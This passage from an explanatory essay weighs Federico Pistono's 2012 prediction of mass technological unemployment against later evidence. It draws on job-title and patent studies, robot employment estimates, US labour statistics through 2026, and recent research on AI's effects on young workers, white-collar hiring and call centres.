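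This is strong evidence against Pistono's 2012 claim that the problem was one for "right now". It is weaker evidence about the 2020s, because the observed data stop in 2019, before modern language models. The projections after 2019 deserve caution, since earlier ones missed badly in both directions. The bureau expected the number of programmers to fall by 3% between 2008 and 2018, but it fell by 41%, a drop the study attributes mostly to offshoring. The bureau also expected the number of freight handlers to fall slightly, but it rose by 27%.

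The table adds the bureau's 2024 figures for truck drivers and cashiers, from its later projections for 2024–34.

| Pistono's example | The machine by late 2026 | American jobs in 2008 | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trucks | Just entering service | 1.80 million heavy-truck drivers | about 2.2 million (2024) |
| Automated shops | Self-checkout, few robots | 3.55 million cashiers | about 3.2 million (2024) |
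| Warehouse robots | Widespread | 2.32 million freight and stock handlers | 2.99 million (2019) |
| Automated news | Widespread for routine stories | 69,300 journalists | 52,000 (2019) |
| Software that reads scans | In use alongside radiologists | 33,300 radiologists | 37,100 (2019) |

Driverless trucks, unmanned camera factories and houses built in a day came late or not at all. The jobs they were expected to replace survived, but this shows only that Pistono's dates were wrong, because nobody has yet seen what happens to those jobs once the machines work. Warehouses and radiology are evidence against his reasoning itself, because the machines came into use there and employers still wanted more people.

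Cashiers come closest to what he predicted. Their number fell by about 12% between 2019 and 2024, although the bureau had projected a fall of only 7% from 2019 to 2029. The study attributed much of the projected decline to self-checkout and mobile payments, neither of which relies heavily on AI. Pistono had expected more advanced machines, but shops can also cut jobs with self-checkout, which mostly shifts the cashier's work to the customer.

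## Whether new jobs have replaced the old ones

Pistono's forecast depends on the claim that new occupations employ too few people to absorb the workers machines displace. In 2012 his main evidence was a table of American jobs.

### The occupation table

The table used 2011 data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics to list seven main occupations that made up 43.88% of the workforce. Pistono asked how many of them technology had created in the past fifty years, and answered, "Not a single one." He added that the jobs technology did create employed very few people and tended to disappear soon afterwards. The book apparently named only one new occupation in half a century, "computer and software engineers," according to the reader's chapter-by-chapter summary. This is compatible with his answer about the table, because the United States had fewer than a million software developers in 2011, too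 few for a list of the largest occupations.

Pistono's seven occupations cannot have been single occupations as the Bureau of Labor Statistics normally defines them. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2012) lists the ten largest in May 2011, from retail salespersons, with 3.3% of jobs, to secretaries, with 1.5%. Together the ten had 20.7% of jobs, and the top seven had about 16%. To reach 43.88%, Pistono must have used much broader groups, which are nearly always old even when they include new kinds of work. Hospitals already employed many technicians in 1961, for example, though none of them operated an MRI scanner. Large occupations also tend to be old, because they usually take decades to grow to millions of workers. His list would therefore have contained few new occupations even if technology had been creating jobs very quickly.

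### New work inside old occupations

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for new jobs within the broad categories. They used the US Census Bureau's index of roughly 30,000 occupational titles, which the bureau uses to classify the job titles people write on its forms. The bureau adds a title when enough people report it. The researchers compared successive editions from 1940 to 2018, discarded additions that only reworded existing titles, and counted the other additions as new work. Some came from technology, such as wind turbine technician and cybersecurity analyst, but others, such as sommelier and drama therapist, did not. The economists estimated that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had a job title added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

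The 60% figure is rough because the index lists titles without counting the people who hold them. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, the method assumed that 5% of its workers were doing new work. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, checked this against the titles that workers wrote on census surveys between 2011 and 2023. They found that 18.3% of workers held titles introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gave about a third. If the older method overstated the share by the same proportion for the period since 1940, the true share would be closer to a third than to 60%. The error is probably smaller over the longer period, since new titles have had more time to attract workers.

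The period since 1970 is close to Pistono's fifty years, and 18.3% of American workers is tens of millions of people. But only about a third of them, or 6% of the workforce, had job titles that the economists linked to new technology. Pistono was therefore roughly right that technology directly creates jobs for a small fraction of people. His mistake was to treat those jobs as the only possible replacements. A laid-off machinist who finds work in a nail salon is no longer unemployed, even though new technology didn't create the job. The replacement doesn't have to be a new kind of job either, since a hospital can hire more nurses.

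Pistono also seems to have been wrong that new jobs soon vanish. Autor and colleagues counted how often job titles appeared in books, and found that mentions of a new title typically took three to five decades to fall by 20% to 50%.

Other findings support Pistono. Autor and colleagues found that new work goes disproportionately to people under 30 and to the highly educated, and least often to those aged 55 to 64. Around 1950, production and clerical jobs made up more than 40% of the new work done by people without four years of college. Their share is now under 25%, and they have been overtaken by health and personal services, which generally pay less. So there is new work for Pistono's middle-aged, unskilled worker, but less of it, and it often pays less than the job he lost.

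Patent evidence also counts against the idea that automation creates its own replacement jobs. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed, as a mail-sorting machine does for mail handlers, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced. A patent for strengthening fingernails, for example, gives nail technicians something more to sell. Augmentation led to new job titles and higher employment in the affected occupations, while automation reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. To isolate causal effects, they used only the variation in patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. They also found signs that the harm from automation had grown since 1980 while the benefit from augmentation had not, but they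 thought their measures were too coarse to be sure.

### The theory of compensation

Economists often cite farming as proof that displaced workers find other jobs. Pistono said that 98% of people worked in farming around 1900. According to David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the American figure was 41% in 1900 and 2% in 2000. Pistono may have confused the share who farmed in 1900 with the share who worked outside farming in 2000. The mistake helped his opponents, because moving 96% of people into other work in a century would take a far more adaptable economy than moving 39%, or about 0.4% a year.

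In the introduction that MishTalk reproduced, Pistono summarised the economists' general reply as the belief that "markets always find a way", which makes it sound like faith. The theory of compensation, which the Socialist Standard reviewer faulted him for not answering, is more definite. In the strong form that Marx attacked, it holds that a machine frees enough capital to employ exactly the workers it displaces. Marx expected fewer new jobs, which would come from industries supplying the newly mechanised ones and from richer owners buying more luxuries and employing more servants. The number of new jobs would depend on how each industry's capital was split between wages and spending on machines and materials, but Pistono never tried to calculate it.

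Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, provide a modern version. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. It also makes production cheaper, so people can buy more, which raises demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks in which people have an advantage bring work back (the reinstatement effect).

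Workers' total pay equals the value of output multiplied by labour's share of it. Suppose automation raises output by 3% but cuts labour's share from 60% to 57%. Total pay is then 1.03 × 57/60, or about 98% of what it was, so either wages or employment must fall. Output would have to rise by more than 5% for total pay to rise.

A machine that barely saves money is the worst kind for workers. If it does a $20 job for $19, someone loses the job and customers have only $1 more to spend on other things. If it does the job for $5, the same person loses the job, but customers have $15 more to spend. Pistono thought falling computing costs made mass unemployment more likely, but they also increase this extra spending, which is the main way new jobs replace old ones, as long as people still do some of the work that customers want next.

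Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated these effects from American industry data. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced demand for labour by about 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement rose to about 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. Productivity also grew more slowly. These changes are the best evidence for Pistono's suspicion that something had changed before 2012. But a shortfall of about a third of a percent a year puts gradual pressure on wages and jobs, and ordinary economic growth can outweigh it.

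### What industrial robots did

The same two economists also measured the effect of robots. They compared American commuting zones, which are local labour markets, from 1990 to 2007 according to how many people worked in industries that were adopting robots. In the published version, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The zones with the most robots had not been doing unusually badly before 1990, which makes it more likely that robots were the cause.

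The economists had to add a model to get a national figure because comparing cities misses the gains they share. If robots make cars cheaper, for example, buyers everywhere benefit, so comparing Detroit with Denver would not detect the gain. MIT Sloan puts the resulting national loss at about 400,000 jobs.

An earlier draft gave somewhat larger estimates, and in 2017 the New York Times reported that automation had been a bigger threat to factory jobs than trade. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the American labour movement, disputed this in *The zombie robot argument lurches on*. It accepted the local estimates but called the assumptions behind the national ones largely unrealistic. Even the highest national estimate, 670,000 jobs over 17 years, came to only 40,000 a year. Acemoglu and Restrepo's own figures implied that trade with China had eliminated three times as many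 jobs. They had also found that other investment in information technology had a neutral or positive effect on local employment, a finding the press mostly ignored.

The institute was right about the size of the effect, but it went too far in concluding that there was "no basis for claiming" that automation would raise unemployment in the future, since there were few robots in 2007. The local results contradict the simplest form of the Luddite fallacy argument, because the lost jobs were not all replaced within 17 years in the places that adopted robots. NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary of the draft, reports that the surrounding area lost an average of 5.6 jobs for each robot installed.

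### The forecast and the job market since 2012

In Pistono's account, the economy collapses when unemployment reaches 30% or 40%. In 2012, the American labour force had about 155 million people, of whom roughly 8%, or 12.4 million, were unemployed. If the labour force stayed the same size, 30% unemployment would mean 46.5 million people out of work. Reaching that level would take a net loss of about 34 million jobs, or 1.7 million a year over twenty years. The loss that MIT Sloan attributes to robots is a little over 1% of those 34 million jobs.

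The bureau's annual averages show the opposite.

| United States | 2012 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with jobs | about 142 million | about 158 million | about 163 million |
| Unemployment rate | 8.1% | 3.7% | about 4.3% |
| Participation, ages 25 to 54 | 81.4% | 82.5% | about 83.5% |
| Participation, everyone 16 and over | 63.7% | 63.1% | about 62.4% |

Unemployment passed 14% in April 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses, but it was below 4% again by early 2022. In November 2026 it was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

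Pistono could object that exponential losses would come mostly in the later years. Suppose the annual loss doubled every two years and added up to 34 million jobs over twenty years. Only about 4 million would be lost in the first fourteen years, and half the total would be lost in the last two. A recovery from a deep recession could hide a loss of 4 million. The figures since 2012 rule out a steady rise to 30% and his claim that the problem was already urgent, but not a sudden rise in the 2030s. Predicting such a rise would require evidence that losses are doubling.

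In his 2014 column, Pistono thought he had such evidence. He pointed out that labour-force participation was falling, that employment had recovered more weakly after each recent recession, and that corporate profits were at a record high. He named a "sharp increase in productivity", mainly from technology, as the chief cause.

Much of the fall in participation was due to ageing. The first baby boomers reached 62, the earliest age for a Social Security pension, in 2008. In July 2014, a month after the column, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers published *The Labor Force Participation Rate Since 2007*, which attributed about half of the three-point fall since 2007 to ageing and about a sixth to the usual effects of a recession. Automation or the unusual severity of the slump, or both, could have contributed to the remaining third.

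Later events suggest that the slump, rather than machines, kept people out of work. Labour force participation among people aged 25 to 54, most of whom are too old for college and too young to retire, rose past its 2007 level of 83.0%. If machines had made these people unemployable, they would not have come back when demand recovered. Rapid productivity growth doesn't explain the weak recoveries either. If machines had been replacing people unusually fast, output per hour should have risen unusually fast too, but it was growing slowly, and the Economic Policy Institute found that investment in computers and software had also slowed.

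### Evidence from the AI years

The figures up to 2022 mostly cover the period before modern language models. Since then, economists have looked for effects on particular groups of workers, who can be harmed long before the national unemployment rate changes.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) gives the most striking early sign of job losses from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the two MIT economists whose remedies Pistono disliked, wrote it with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and followed each age group from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers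 in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do tasks outright, and did not appear in those where they mostly used it as an aid.

The 13% figure is adjusted for anything that affected a whole company, such as a bad year for sales, but other causes remain possible. Technology firms had hired heavily in 2021, and interest rates rose steeply in 2022. A firm that needed to cut spending may have stopped hiring junior programmers while keeping its cleaners and sales staff, which would look like an effect of AI. But the pattern also appeared when the economists left out technology firms, so this is less likely to be the full explanation.

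The number of young employees can fall without dismissals, because people are 22 to 25 for only four years and the group shrinks quickly if firms stop recruiting. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger distinguished dismissals from slower hiring in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using the career histories of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They found that from early 2023, junior employment fell at firms that had advertised for staff to introduce generative AI, relative to other firms, mostly because hiring slowed. The firms that adopted AI first may have differed in other ways, so the finding suggests but does not prove that AI caused the fall.

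For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to chatbots, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who had adopted chatbots with people who had not, before and after the tools arrived. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but their pay and hours did not change, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 1%. This is strong evidence about people who already had jobs in 2023 and 2024, but a comparison of existing workers is much less likely to detect people who never got a first job. The data also end before AI agents could complete much work on their own.

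*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from Yale University's Budget Lab, measured how far the mix of occupations in the whole American workforce had shifted in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix had changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, by about one percentage point, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. The method would detect a mass movement out of office work, but it would easily miss a fall in hiring among people in their early twenties, who are a small part of the workforce.

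By late 2026 the gap was visible in a much larger group, white-collar workers. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The November report attributed the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and suggested AI as a possible cause.

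The 1.5 million figure assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, but white-collar employment grew quickly in the 2010s, when borrowing was cheap, and might have slowed anyway. The fall of 700,000 doesn't rely on that assumption, but it is measured from April 2023, just after a hiring boom. Even if AI caused the entire fall, the economy as a whole gained 3.7 million jobs in the same period. Pistono's forecast requires total employment to shrink, or at least to fall far behind the number of people who want to work.

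Low unemployment is also a less reliable sign of a healthy job market than it was in 2012. In November 2026, American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs and hiring had stalled, yet the unemployment rate was 4.0%. Because more people are retiring and immigration is much lower, the country now needs far fewer new jobs each month to keep the rate steady than the 130,000 it needed in 2011. A graduate who wanted an office job but took one in a café also counts as employed, so a shortage of good first jobs can last for years without raising unemployment much.

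Call centres are the clearest case so far of an entire occupation shrinking as AI spreads. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global employment in call centres was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Offshoring is a poor explanation, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila doesn't change the global total, but better websites and apps could have contributed. In the Philippines, however, contact centres and other outsourcing firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association, cited in the Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

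Revelio also found that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the people who left their jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.
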